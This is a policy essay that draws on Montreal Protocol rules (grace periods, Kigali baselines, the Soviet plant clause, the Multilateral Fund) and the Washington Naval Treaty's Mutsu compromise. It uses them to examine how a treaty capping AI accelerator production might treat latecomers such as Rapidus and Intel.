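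Other countries missed even the freeze. Yemen consumed 1,023 tonnes in 2001 against a baseline of 349, though it was among the countries asking for their baselines to be revised. Libya and Cameroon were about 40 per cent above their baselines. These were small amounts by world standards. When UNEP published the data, it had no 2001 figures from China or India, the two largest Article 5 producers, so the early cuts elsewhere are not evidence about either country.

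China closed most of its remaining CFC plants in 2007 and India ended production in 2008, both ahead of the January 2010 deadline. By that date, nearly all Article 5 countries had reported an end to CFC consumption, apart from exempted uses such as asthma inhalers. On the reported figures, the grace period worked as intended, and countries that had entered late joined the others in phasing out CFCs.

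### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The reported figures were incomplete. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues found that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, while governments were reporting almost no production. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but the researchers concluded that leakage could not easily explain the rise and that someone was probably making the chemical again.

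In 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern mainland China. Using air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, they estimated that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, with most of the increase coming from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from most other parts of the world, so the origin of the rest remained uncertain.

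The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile interviewed Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government increased inspections and closed some illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise, and much of the drop came from eastern China, according to two further papers published in 2021, one by Montzka's group and one by a team led by Sunyoung Park.

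The additional emissions equalled about 4 per cent of the CFC-11 that the treaty's members consumed in 1986, and they did not undo the phase-out. They also do not prove that the grace period was a mistake, since the illegal production came after it had ended and China might have built a CFC industry without it. But the delay had let the industry expand in a country where many small firms later had a reason to cheat, and the treaty relied on governments to report what those firms did. Scientists discovered the problem only because CFC-11 escapes into the air. AI chips leave no such trace, although a factory that can make them is much harder to hide than a small chemical plant.

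### Countries that changed class

Article 5 has no rule that removes countries from the favoured class when they become rich. South Korea and Singapore became rich after joining and stayed in it. The 0.3-kilogram test determined who entered, and countries could not qualify by reducing their consumption after the closing date of 1 January 1999.

In the early years, most countries that changed status moved into the developing-country group, known as Article 5 countries. South Africa was not on the list of developing countries in 1990 but had Article 5 status by 2002. Armenia applied for the status in 2002, after its reported consumption for 2000 had exceeded the limits for developed countries. Cyprus, Malta and Romania gave up the status around the time they joined the European Union.

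Countries could also lose Article 5 status for failing to report data. In 1994 the parties decided that a country that had not reported any could be classified under Article 5 temporarily, for two years, with an extension of up to two more if it had asked for help. This time limit gave countries a reason to supply the figures on which their later limits would depend. In 2002 UNEP classified 13 parties as temporary Article 5 countries because they had not reported any data.

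A chip treaty that copied the Protocol's list of developing countries would produce strange results. South Korea, the home of SK Hynix and Samsung, would get extra time to expand, as would China. Japan would have to freeze Rapidus's production at zero.

### The Kigali Amendment builds growth into the baseline

The parties used a more elaborate version of the grace period for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them.

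The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) contains two schedules for Article 5 parties, both later than the main schedule for developed countries. The parties put India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Arab Gulf monarchies on the later of the two. These are mostly hot countries, and several had argued that their demand for air conditioning was only beginning to grow. China and most other developing countries are on the earlier schedule.

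| | Most developed countries | Most Article 5 parties | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for average HFC use | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Added to that average | 15% of HCFC baseline | 65% of HCFC baseline | 65% of HCFC baseline |
| First limit | 90% of baseline in 2019 | Freeze in 2024 | Freeze in 2028 |
| First cut below a freeze | – | To 90% in 2029 | To 90% in 2032 |
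| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

HCFCs are an earlier generation of substitutes that the parties were already phasing out. Countries that gave them up would often switch to HFCs, so the negotiators added part of each country's past HCFC use to its HFC baseline. Suppose two countries each used HFCs equal to 100 units of carbon dioxide a year in their baseline years, and each had an HCFC baseline of 100. A developed country would get a baseline of 115 and an immediate limit of 103.5. A country on the earlier Article 5 schedule would get a baseline of 165, so it could increase its use by 65 per cent and stay within the freeze.

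This resembles a growth allowance, but the extra amount depends on the country's record with an older product. Rapidus has no older product, so it would gain nothing. Intel might gain if the parties let it count part of its PC processor output toward its baseline for AI accelerators.

Unlike the CFC rules, Kigali also ends with limits well above zero, so the baselines continue to determine each country's limit indefinitely. In the example, the developed country would finish with 17 units and the developing country with 33. Trade restrictions against countries that haven't joined are not due to begin until 2033, and only if at least 70 parties have ratified the amendment. A country can therefore wait much longer to decide whether to join than it could with CFCs.

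### A test based on output

For AI chips, the parties would have to replace development status, the first condition in Article 5. The second condition already measures a quantity, consumption. The parties could drop the list of countries, measure production instead, and offer a delay to any party whose output of AI accelerators was below a threshold, which would make Japan eligible.

The threshold should not depend on population. Suppose the parties set a per-person ceiling just high enough for Japan to run Rapidus at its planned 25,000 wafers a month. With about 123 million people, Japan would need about 2.4 wafers a year for every thousand inhabitants. The same ceiling would let China, with 1.4 billion people, produce about 285,000 wafers a month. This is the same problem as the 300,000 tonnes of CFCs, but China is already building its chip industry, so it would be much more likely to use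 its allowance.

Under a fixed ceiling of 25,000 wafers a month for each state, China would get no more than Japan, though China might reject a rule that ignored the size of its economy. The United States might not qualify for the delay if the parties counted TSMC's Arizona factories toward its total, and Intel would then lose the delay because of a competitor's success.

The parties could apply the ceiling to companies instead. Rapidus would then qualify, as would Intel if only AI accelerators counted. Governments could evade the rule by setting up several small companies, so the parties would have to treat companies under common ownership or control as one. They would also have to limit how much a qualifying company could make during the delay, because Intel could otherwise add far more to world supply than Rapidus.

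The restriction to "basic domestic needs" would be hard to keep, because Rapidus may not fill its plant without customers abroad. If the parties dropped the restriction, latecomers could use the delay to take business from TSMC, which would then have a reason to oppose the delay.

The end of the grace period poses a more serious difficulty. Developing countries' extra CFCs were tolerable because established producers were closing their plants and everyone's limit would eventually be zero. Users could switch to other chemicals. A cap on AI chips would hold output steady, and a foundry could not replace accelerators with another product and keep the same business. When the grace period ended, the latecomer's output would either add to the total permanently or displace other producers' output.

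The baseline would therefore be worth much more than it was for CFCs. If the parties set it from output in the last three years of the delay, Rapidus would have a reason to run its plant at full capacity even if that meant selling chips at a loss. The Kigali limits are a closer precedent on this point than the CFC limits, but they still fall to a fifth of the baseline or less.

The parties would also have to decide when the delay starts. Developing countries could use their extra CFCs at once because they could import them. Rapidus would first have to get its process working, so a three-year delay from the start of 2027 could expire soon after Rapidus made its first data-centre chips. Counting the three years from a company's first commercial wafer would solve this for Rapidus, but any state could then keep a claim to future quota open for years by announcing a factory and building it slowly.

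## Allowances for factories and ships already under construction

A deadline for finishing the factory would stop a state from keeping such a claim open for years. Article 2(6) of the Montreal Protocol sets a deadline of this kind for countries outside the Article 5 group. It let them count CFC and halon plants that were still unfinished in 1986, their baseline year. The five powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 had the same problem with half-built battleships and settled it ship by ship.

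### A clause for Soviet factories

The negotiators wrote Article 2(6) with the Soviet Union in mind, although the text does not name it. Soviet five-year plans had the force of law, and the plan for 1986–90 provided for new CFC plants that a freeze at the 1986 level would have left idle. The original text, in the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), let a party add a plant's production to its 1986 figure on these conditions:

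- The party was already building the plant, or had signed a contract for it, before 16 September 1987, the day governments adopted the Protocol.
- Its national legislation had provided for the plant before 1 January 1987.
- It finished the plant by 31 December 1990.
- The plant's output did not raise the party's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person a year.

Paragraph 7 also obliged the party to notify the treaty's secretariat no later than the moment it added the production.

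The completion deadline was the last day of the Soviet plan. The deadline for legislation fell eight and a half months before the Protocol was adopted, which made the clause hard to abuse. A government that saw the treaty coming in the summer of 1987 could still sign a contract for a new plant, but it was too late to pass the law the clause required.

The ceiling of 0.5 kilograms per person per year was generous, two-thirds higher than the one for developing countries. It would have allowed the Soviet Union, with about 280 million people, to consume some 140,000 tonnes a year, around an eighth of world production in 1986. The treaty subtracts exports when calculating consumption, so output that a new plant sold abroad did not count towards the ceiling.

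A party could add "the production from such facilities", but the text does not specify whether this meant the plant's rated capacity, its output in the first year or its output once it was running normally. These figures may not differ much for a chemical plant, but for a chip plant the largest can be several times the smallest.

The allowance lost its value faster than the 1987 schedule had provided for. Under that schedule, a plant that could make 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year would have added 20,000 tonnes to its owner's limit until mid-1993, 16,000 until mid-1998 and 10,000 from then on, with no end date. The parties then tightened the limits. Under the amended text, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the same plant would have added 5,000 tonnes a year in 1994 and 1995 and nothing from 1996, apart from exempted production. A plant that opened on the last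 permitted day therefore had about three years at full output.

The parties also extended the clause to another group of chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride, but kept the old dates so that nobody could use the extension to start a new factory. The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in November 1988 and dissolved in December 1991, a year after the completion deadline. The clause had little time to affect Soviet production, and it probably served mainly to make the treaty acceptable to a government that had already committed to the plants.

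### The battleship *Mutsu*

The Washington conference aimed to limit capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened it on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the powers abandon their building programmes and scrap some older ships. Each power's share would reflect its "existing naval strength", measured in tons, according to a telegram published by the US State Department.

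Measures of existing strength depended on how unfinished ships were counted, because all three of the largest navies had ships on order or under construction. The American method counted a half-finished ship as half its tonnage. By this method Japan's strength was nearer 50 than 60 per cent of the American or British level, so Hughes could present a share of 60 per cent as generous, although Japanese naval experts wanted 70 per cent.

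The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (HMSO, 1924) gives the final limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start a new capital ship for ten years.

Japan objected more to the rule's effect on one ship than to the rule itself. Hughes had listed the *Mutsu*, a new battleship of 33,800 tons, among the unfinished vessels to be scrapped. Hansard (1921) records that nine months earlier the British government had expected Japan to complete it by mid-1921. The Japanese navy commissioned it on 24 October, 19 days before the conference opened, yet Old Tokyo's *Imperial Japanese Navy battleship Mutsu, c. 1925* describes it as still fitting out when the delegates met. Both may be true,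 since a navy can commission a ship before workers have installed everything. Schoolchildren had donated money towards the *Mutsu*, which made it awkward for any Japanese government to scrap it.

According to the Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*, Japan accepted the ratio but pleaded to keep the ship because feeling in Japan was so intense. Arthur Balfour, for Britain, agreed on condition that the ratio stayed the same and Japan scrapped older tonnage instead. Japan gave up the *Settsu*, a ten-year-old battleship.

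The other two powers then claimed compensation. In a statement carried by the Press Association's *Smaller Navies*, Hughes conceded that the difference in tonnage was small but argued that the difference in efficiency was considerable. With the *Mutsu*, Japan would have two ships of the latest design, which drew on the lessons of the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The United States would therefore finish two of its own, which were about 90 per cent complete, and scrap the older *North Dakota* and *Delaware*.

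Britain had no comparable ship under construction. It had ordered new ones, but the Navy General Board, a naval-history site, describes those orders as bargaining chips that the government formalised a few weeks before the conference and that the Treasury never intended to fund. Britain nevertheless gained the right to build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each in exchange for four older ones. Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons in May 1922 that the government had "no alternative" to building them if the ratios were to hold (Hansard, 1922).

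To let Japan keep 33,800 tons, the powers allowed the United States to finish 65,200 tons of new ships and Britain to build 70,000, or four tons for every ton Japan kept. The two scrapped 131,500 tons of older ships in return, so their combined tonnage rose by only 3,700. The bargain barely changed total tonnage, which the treaty limited, but it raised the number of modern battleships by five.

### Conversions, delays and later building rights

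The treaty also let each power turn up to two of the hulls it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers, which had a separate limit. The United States did this with the unfinished *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The shipyards saved part of their investment, and the powers kept to their battleship limits, though carriers turned out to be more important weapons than battleships.

A rule on delays prevented a navy from keeping an old ship by building its replacement slowly. Normally the navy had to start disabling the old ship when the new one was complete. If the new ship was late, the navy had to start within four years of laying the new ship's keel.

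France and Italy had built little during the First World War and received a different concession. They could lay down replacements in 1927, 1929 and 1931, while the others had to wait until late 1931. This did not raise their limits. France began with about 24 per cent more tonnage than its limit allowed, so it had to shrink its fleet as it modernised it. France did not start its first new battleship until 1932, and Italy waited until 1934. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let both countries keep the building rights they had not used.

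France remained dissatisfied with its share despite the concession. When it ratified the treaty in 1923, it declared that the tonnage ratios did not reflect the importance of each power's maritime interests and could not apply to other classes of ship.

### Whether the ratio drove Japan out

Any of the five parties could end the Washington treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, with 31 December 1936 as the earliest end date. Japan gave notice in December 1934. A common reading is that Japan left because the treaty kept its navy at three-fifths the size of the American or British navy for as long as the treaty lasted.

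Japan's own demands support this reading, because they show that it cared about the ratio between fleets. Its delegates went to the London conference of 1930 to win a fleet 70 per cent as large as their rivals', as Time reported. At the next London conference, which opened in December 1935, they asked for a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum for every country. According to another US State Department telegram, the Americans replied that this could not serve as a basis for agreement. Japan left the conference after the others refused its demand.

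But the ratio was the same in 1934 as in 1922, so it cannot explain why Japan left when it did. Japan had accepted it when relations with the other powers were better, and for reasons that went beyond ships. In 1921 the foreign minister, Yasuya Uchida, took the question out of the naval experts' hands so that the delegation could settle it as part of a wider agreement on the Pacific, according to a report from Tokyo in the US State Department records. He argued that Japan must not be isolated. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which made it safer for Japan to accept a smaller fleet.

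By 1934 that wider agreement had broken down. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations, and opponents of the treaties had become the stronger faction in its navy. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, found that throughout naval disarmament, states were less likely to agree on limits the deeper the antagonism between them.

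France and Italy offer a rough test of whether a low ratio is enough to drive a country out, because the treaty gave them identical tonnage. France signed the successor treaty, but in May 1936 the chief American delegate named Italy and Japan as the two Washington powers that had not (Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). Italy was by then at odds with Britain and France over its invasion of Ethiopia. France's signature suggests that a low ratio alone was not enough to make a country leave.

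The ratio was probably a long-standing grievance that became decisive once Japan's leaders stopped valuing good relations with the other signatories. The *Mutsu* bargain could not have prevented this, because it saved a ship that Japan already had in 1921 and did not address the fleet that Japan would want in 1934. An allowance for Rapidus's IIM-1 would have the same weakness, since it would cover the plant under construction but give Japan no claim to a second one.

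### Dates and proof for a chip plant

A chip treaty could copy the Montreal clause with different dates. If states adopted a cap on 1 January 2027 and kept the same intervals, a plant would qualify only if national law had provided for it by mid-April 2026, it was under construction or contracted for by the end of 2026, and its owner finished it by mid-April 2030.

Rapidus could satisfy the first two conditions. Construction of its IIM-1 plant began in 2023. The government's ¥100 billion investment of February 2026 came through a public agency under Japan's Act on Facilitation of Information Processing, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Rapidus Secures ¥267.6 Billion to Advance 2nm Semiconductor Production* (2026). But that act authorises an investment in a company, not a plant of a particular size, whereas a Soviet plan could specify both the investment and the size of the plant. To prevent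 Japan from claiming whatever capacity suited it, the parties would need a second document that fixed the planned figure, such as the business plan that Rapidus submitted to the industry ministry.

Intel's plants in Arizona and Ohio would also pass, because Intel was building in both states well before the cut-off. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided money for American chip factories.

| Condition | Rapidus IIM-1 | Intel Fab 62, Arizona | Intel Ohio |
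|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction by the end of 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support in national law by April 2026 | Yes, but without a stated capacity | Yes | Yes |
| Complete by April 2030 | Probably, if the latest schedule holds | Probably | Doubtful |
| Working process at the cut-off | No | Yes, 18A | Depends on the process Intel installs |
| Committed outside customers at the cut-off | No large order | One undisclosed customer for the process, not necessarily for this plant | None announced |

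Intel's Ohio site is a doubtful case because the company said in early 2025 that it would not finish the first plant there until about 2030. Intel now wants to finish sooner, and a treaty deadline would give it another reason to do so.

Announcing a factory costs far less than building one, so the test of commitment would have to exclude factories that exist only on paper, as some of Britain's battleships did. Money already spent is better evidence of commitment than money promised. In February 2026 Rapidus had commitments of about ¥1.7 trillion from all sources towards an estimated ¥4 trillion for its first year of expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors*. If the parties had given Rapidus partial credit in proportion to its funding, as the Americans did for half-built ships, it would have received a little over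 40 per cent of its planned capacity. That would have kept the allowance small but might have left the plant too small to survive.

### A building without a process, a plant without customers

Under the Montreal wording, IIM-1 would be eligible as a building but would gain nothing until it produced something, because the clause adds only a plant's production. This hardly mattered for CFCs, because chemical companies had made them for decades and could expect a finished plant to work. A chip plant, however, may have a cleanroom, an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine and a full staff and still produce no sellable chips.

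Technical milestones can also mislead. Jacobs reported in 2026 that measurements on Rapidus's test transistors showed the intended electrical characteristics, but by November the company reportedly still had no working memory cells. If a treaty had counted the transistors as proof of a working process, Rapidus would have received its full quota too early.

A sensible rule would set quota aside for an unfinished plant on the basis of its building and machines. It would release that quota only as inspectors confirmed that the plant's own line was producing chips that passed a standard test. The parties would have to choose the test before the cut-off, since they would otherwise repeat the argument over whether the *Mutsu* was finished.

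Whether to require customer orders is a harder question. A signed order is good evidence that somebody wants the output, and requiring one would expose plants that a government had built only to claim quota. But customers would hesitate to order from Rapidus before it had a quota, so if the treaty required orders first, the company could get neither. The parties could instead grant the quota without orders and take back whatever the plant left unused for, say, two years. Rapidus would then bear the commercial risk it bears today, without an added barrier from the treaty.

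Intel's Fab 62 will be able to make accelerators, but Intel has been building it mainly to make its own processors. If the treaty capped only accelerators, Intel could present the whole plant as unfinished accelerator capacity and claim a quota far above what it had planned to make. The ceiling in the clause would have to prevent this. It could limit the claim to the accelerator output in plans that Intel had filed before the cut-off. A fixed maximum for each company would be simpler to check, but it would treat large and small plants alike.

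Established producers would probably ask for something in return for these concessions. They might offer to replace old production lines with new ones, as Britain and the United States did with their warships. If the treaty limited the number of wafers, this could greatly increase the computing power of the chips produced without changing the wafer total, because a newer process puts more transistors on each wafer. The parties could refuse all compensation, but Japan was allowed to keep the *Mutsu* only because its rivals were compensated too.

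### What a missed date would do to Rapidus

Under the Montreal clause, a country whose new plant opened late would lose the whole addition to its baseline, however short the delay. The Soviet Union could tolerate that risk because it would still have had its large 1986 baseline. Intel could tolerate it too if its existing output counted. Rapidus has no other output, so if it finished its plant a month after the deadline, its baseline would be zero, and it would have to use the plant for chips outside the cap or close it.

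Rapidus now plans to start with standard chips by March 2028 and add high-performance AI chips in fiscal 2028 or later, so whether it met the date could depend on what the parties meant by "complete". Its current plan would meet a deadline of 31 March 2028 if any commercial chip counted, but not if only AI accelerators did. The April 2030 deadline would leave it at least a year to spare if it added AI chips in fiscal 2028, but less if it added them later.

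Rivals could also cause the delay. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto over equipment sales. If either used it to hold up a machine until the deadline had passed, the quota set aside for Rapidus would become available to others. To prevent this, the time an application was pending would have to be excluded from the deadline.

A gradual penalty would do less damage than cancelling the whole allowance at a missed deadline. Rapidus might lose a twenty-fourth of its allowance for each month of delay, so that a plant six months late would keep three-quarters and one two years late would get nothing. The company would still have a strong reason to hurry, and its lenders could estimate what a delay would cost. If Rapidus lost its whole allowance, Japan could ask another state to transfer some of its production quota. The Montreal Protocol allows such transfers as long as the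 combined total stays within the limits, but Japan would need to find a state willing to give up the quota.

The naval rule on late replacements would not help here. It forced a navy to retire an old ship even if the new one was behind schedule, so the delay left that same navy short of a ship. If established producers had to cut output on a fixed date to make room for Rapidus, and Rapidus fell behind, they would lose output because of a delay they had not caused, and their customers would go short of chips that Rapidus could not yet supply. It would be better for them to give up quota in step with the number of wafers Rapidus had shown it could make.

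## Payments to latecomers through the Multilateral Fund

States can also compensate a latecomer for its losses without changing its quota. Members of the Montreal Protocol have done this since 1991 through the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India had refused to join the treaty without such a fund.

### Why China and India held out

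The 1987 treaty promised developing countries help with substitutes for CFCs, but it didn't specify an amount or set up a fund. China and India had done little damage to the ozone layer, and both were beginning to make refrigerators in large numbers. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, and Western chemical companies held many of the patents. Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, argued that the countries that had done the damage should pay to repair it.

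China and India were also in a strong bargaining position. Both made their own CFCs, so a ban on sales to non-members could not cut off their supply, although they would lose export markets for refrigerators. Outside the treaty, they could expand production without limit and offset much of the other countries' cuts.

The United States opposed a new fund until about two weeks before the London meeting of June 1990. It feared that paying for ozone protection would commit it to paying far more for climate change. The final text therefore includes a clause stating that the arrangement is "without prejudice" to future arrangements on other environmental issues.

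The parties gave the Fund $160 million for 1991–93 and agreed to add up to $80 million as more countries joined, with the additional money meant mainly for China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. Both could have claimed the ten-year grace period since 1987 but had not, which suggests that the money mattered more. Trade restrictions were also tightening in those years, so the money was probably not the only reason they joined.

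### Obligations that depend on aid

A month before the London meeting, the head of UNEP proposed making developing countries' duty to follow the schedule "subject to" financial assistance and the transfer of technology, including the technology to make the substitutes (UNEP, *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism*, 1990). A country that received too little could easily have argued that it had no obligation.

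The adopted text is weaker. Developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" finance and technology, but a shortfall does not cancel their obligations. A country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the aid is inadequate may notify the secretariat. The parties decide at their next meeting how to respond, and nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against that country until they do. Donors that underpaid therefore risked being unable to enforce the limits.

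The promise on technology is vaguer. UNEP's text of the London Amendment requires each government to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes under "fair and most favourable conditions". Governments could hardly promise more, because private companies owned most of the technology, but the Fund could pay for patents and royalties.

### Who pays and who decides

Countries outside the Article 5 group pay into the Fund according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which divides the UN's own budget mainly by national income. The May 1990 draft also left open the option of charging each country in proportion to its 1986 use of ozone-depleting chemicals.

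The draft set contributions by the UN scale, with the United States at 25 per cent, Japan at 13 per cent and the Soviet Union at 11 per cent. Japan would have owed about $21 million of a $160 million budget. The contributions had to be additional to existing aid, so donors could not relabel money they were already giving.

Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the Executive Committee, which approves the spending. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. The rule is meant to ensure "that neither donors nor recipients dominate", according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*. With all 14 members voting, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. Four members of either group can therefore block a project or condition that every member of the other group supports.

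On the council in the MIRI draft, by contrast, Japan would have no vote on whether it received compensation or how much.

### Calculating an incremental cost

The Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs". It pays the difference between what a company spends under the treaty and what it would have spent without it, and the committee must agree to the figure. The 1990 draft also required applicants to choose the most cost-effective option and to take account of any savings.

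This example uses invented figures for a refrigerator factory that switches from CFCs to a substitute, and it assumes that the Fund covers two years of higher running costs.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment, safety measures and training | $1,000,000 |
| Dearer chemicals, $200,000 a year for two years | + $400,000 |
| Savings on energy and waste, $50,000 a year for two years | − $100,000 |
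| Incremental cost | $1,300,000 |
| Deduction for 20 per cent ownership by a company from a developed country | − $260,000 |
| Grant | $1,040,000 |

The deduction keeps the Fund from subsidising multinationals. Under the 1990 draft, the Fund was to consider foreign ownership, and the experts who estimate the Fund's needs still take 15 per cent off the cost of manufacturing projects to account for it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

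If the factory would have replaced its old machines within a year anyway, most of the $1 million would not be an incremental cost. The owner has an incentive to deny this, and the committee has to judge a plan that the owner may never have written down.

A company that closes a plant has no conversion costs. The parties' list of eligible costs therefore also covers "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of capacity that used to make the controlled chemicals, provided the owner does not replace it with capacity to make substitutes. Of the costs on the list, this is the closest to the cost of an idle chip plant.

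### How much money the Fund has had

The Fund had financed more than $2 billion of work by late 2008, according to NEFCO (2008), a Nordic environmental lender. By 2023 it had approved more than $4 billion. The budgets have risen and then fallen:

| Period | Budget |
|---|---|
| 1991–93 | $160 million, with up to $80 million more as countries joined |
| 2009–11 | $490 million |
| 2024–26 | $965 million |
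| 2027–29 | $695 million |

Most individual grants are small. In 2026 the committee approved $14 million for 43 projects of the UN's industrial development agency in 22 countries, an average of about $330,000 per project (Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*). First-stage plans for reducing HFCs in 91 countries received $174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million per country (Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026)).

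The parties agreed on a $695 million budget for 2027–29 in Kigali in the early hours of 7 November 2026. Only $360 million of it is new money, and $335 million is left over from earlier periods, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The total is 41 to 57 per cent of the $1.69 billion to $1.23 billion that the treaty's expert panel had estimated was needed (allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*). The secretariat calls the budget adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates said it did not match what countries would need.

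The unspent money had weakened the recipients' case. In July, Australia and the United States argued that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) had described the underspending as a series of missed opportunities and urged the committee to approve more.

Part of the dispute comes from how the parties set baselines. They told the expert panel to estimate funding for cuts measured from each country's baseline, not from its actual consumption. The Kigali baselines include room for growth, so a country's baseline can be well above what it uses, and the estimate may then include money for cutting consumption that never happened. Japan, Canada, the European Union and the United States asked the panel to use actual consumption. A chip treaty that combined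 a growth allowance with compensation would have the same problem, because a company could claim payment for quota it had never been able to use.

### Buying out CFC production

In its early years the Fund mostly paid for individual factories to stop using the chemicals. Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman called the Fund a "partial success story" in the title of their 1996 study. They credited it with bringing reluctant developing countries into the treaty but found it slower to turn contributions into finished projects.

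The committee then agreed, in 1999, to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production by 2010. Each government accepted a falling annual limit, and the Fund paid in instalments. Before each payment, auditors visited the plants and compared their reported output with the raw materials they had used. The committee could reduce later instalments if a country exceeded its limit.

China made about 50,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1997, so it received about $3,000 for each tonne of annual production it gave up. India received about $3,600 per tonne. India had exported roughly 70 per cent of its output, so much of its payment compensated for lost export sales. This is relevant to Rapidus, which may need foreign customers to fill its plant.

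Both countries finished early, but scientists later traced illegal CFC-11 to eastern China. The payments had closed the known factories, but people still knew how to make CFCs, and the auditors, who checked the plants on their list, could not stop anyone from building others.

In 2013 the committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to stop producing HCFCs, the next generation of chemicals, for controlled uses by 2030. China agreed to dismantle the production lines, including surplus lines that were already idle. It also agreed not to switch the subsidised plants to making HCFCs as a raw material for other products, a use the treaty does not limit.

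### Does paying for closure reward building?

If owners expect compensation for closing a plant, they have a reason to build one, or at least to keep an unprofitable one open until the money arrives. To discourage this, the Fund's committee decided not to pay to convert any capacity that companies installed after 25 July 1995. It later set a cut-off of September 2007 for HCFCs, and the parties chose January 2020 or January 2024 for HFCs, depending on the country's schedule.

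A carbon-credit scheme outside the Fund shows how strong the incentive can be. HFC-23 is a waste gas from the production of HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and traps more than 14,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Companies can burn it cheaply. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, plants in developing countries could earn credits for burning the gas and sell them to buyers in rich countries.

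The credits were worth far more than what it cost to burn the gas. Burning a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, based on an earlier estimate of the gas's warming effect. If a plant produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with every tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22, it earned 351 credits per tonne of refrigerant. At €10 a credit, that came to about €3,500, more than the refrigerant usually sold for. Michael Wara of Stanford University estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for cuts that would have cost less than €100 million.

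The scheme's managers approved the first crediting rules in 2003. In 2005, concerned that companies would build plants just to earn credits, they excluded new plants and limited the credits to each existing plant's past output. The rules also capped the waste rate that could earn credits at 3 per cent. These limits discouraged companies from building plants for the credits, but not from letting existing plants produce more HFC-23 than necessary. In 2011, the researcher Lambert Schneider found from monitoring data that some plants produced less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The managers lowered the cap to 1 per cent that year. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits from May 2013.

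The parties to the Montreal Protocol took a different approach in the Kigali Amendment, which requires producers to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable from 2020. The Fund pays towards the cost in developing countries. Plants no longer earn a windfall, but they have also lost a reason to measure and report every tonne. In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues calculated that global HFC-23 emissions had reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, although China and India had reported destroying nearly all of their HFC-23. The gap was still unexplained in November 2026, when the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily.

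The episode is a reason not to pay chipmakers a fixed sum for every wafer a plant does not make. If that sum exceeded what the plant could earn by running, a company would profit most by installing machines, claiming full capacity and leaving them switched off. A single payment based on audited costs incurred before a cut-off date would be safer. Inspectors would find compliance easier to check than with HFC-23, because they would only have to confirm that a large, conspicuous factory was not running.

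### What Rapidus would lose

Suppose a treaty allowed Rapidus no output at all. A payment that left the company no worse off would have to equal the revenue it lost minus the expenses it avoided:

annual payment = wafers not made × (price per wafer − running cost per wafer)

The running cost includes only expenses that stop when the line stops, such as materials and part of the electricity bill. It excludes depreciation, loan repayments and most salaries, which continue. At the planned 25,000 wafers a month, with an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer and a running cost of $5,000, the payment would be $4.5 billion a year. Over three years, one company would receive $13.5 billion, about 19 times the Multilateral Fund's whole budget for 2027–29.

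That figure assumes Rapidus could sell every wafer. If it had orders for only 10,000 a month, its loss would be $1.8 billion a year. China and India could show years of CFC sales, but Rapidus has no sales record, so the committee would have to guess how many customers it might have won. Japan would presumably submit Rapidus's business plan, and the donors would point to the shortage of firm orders.

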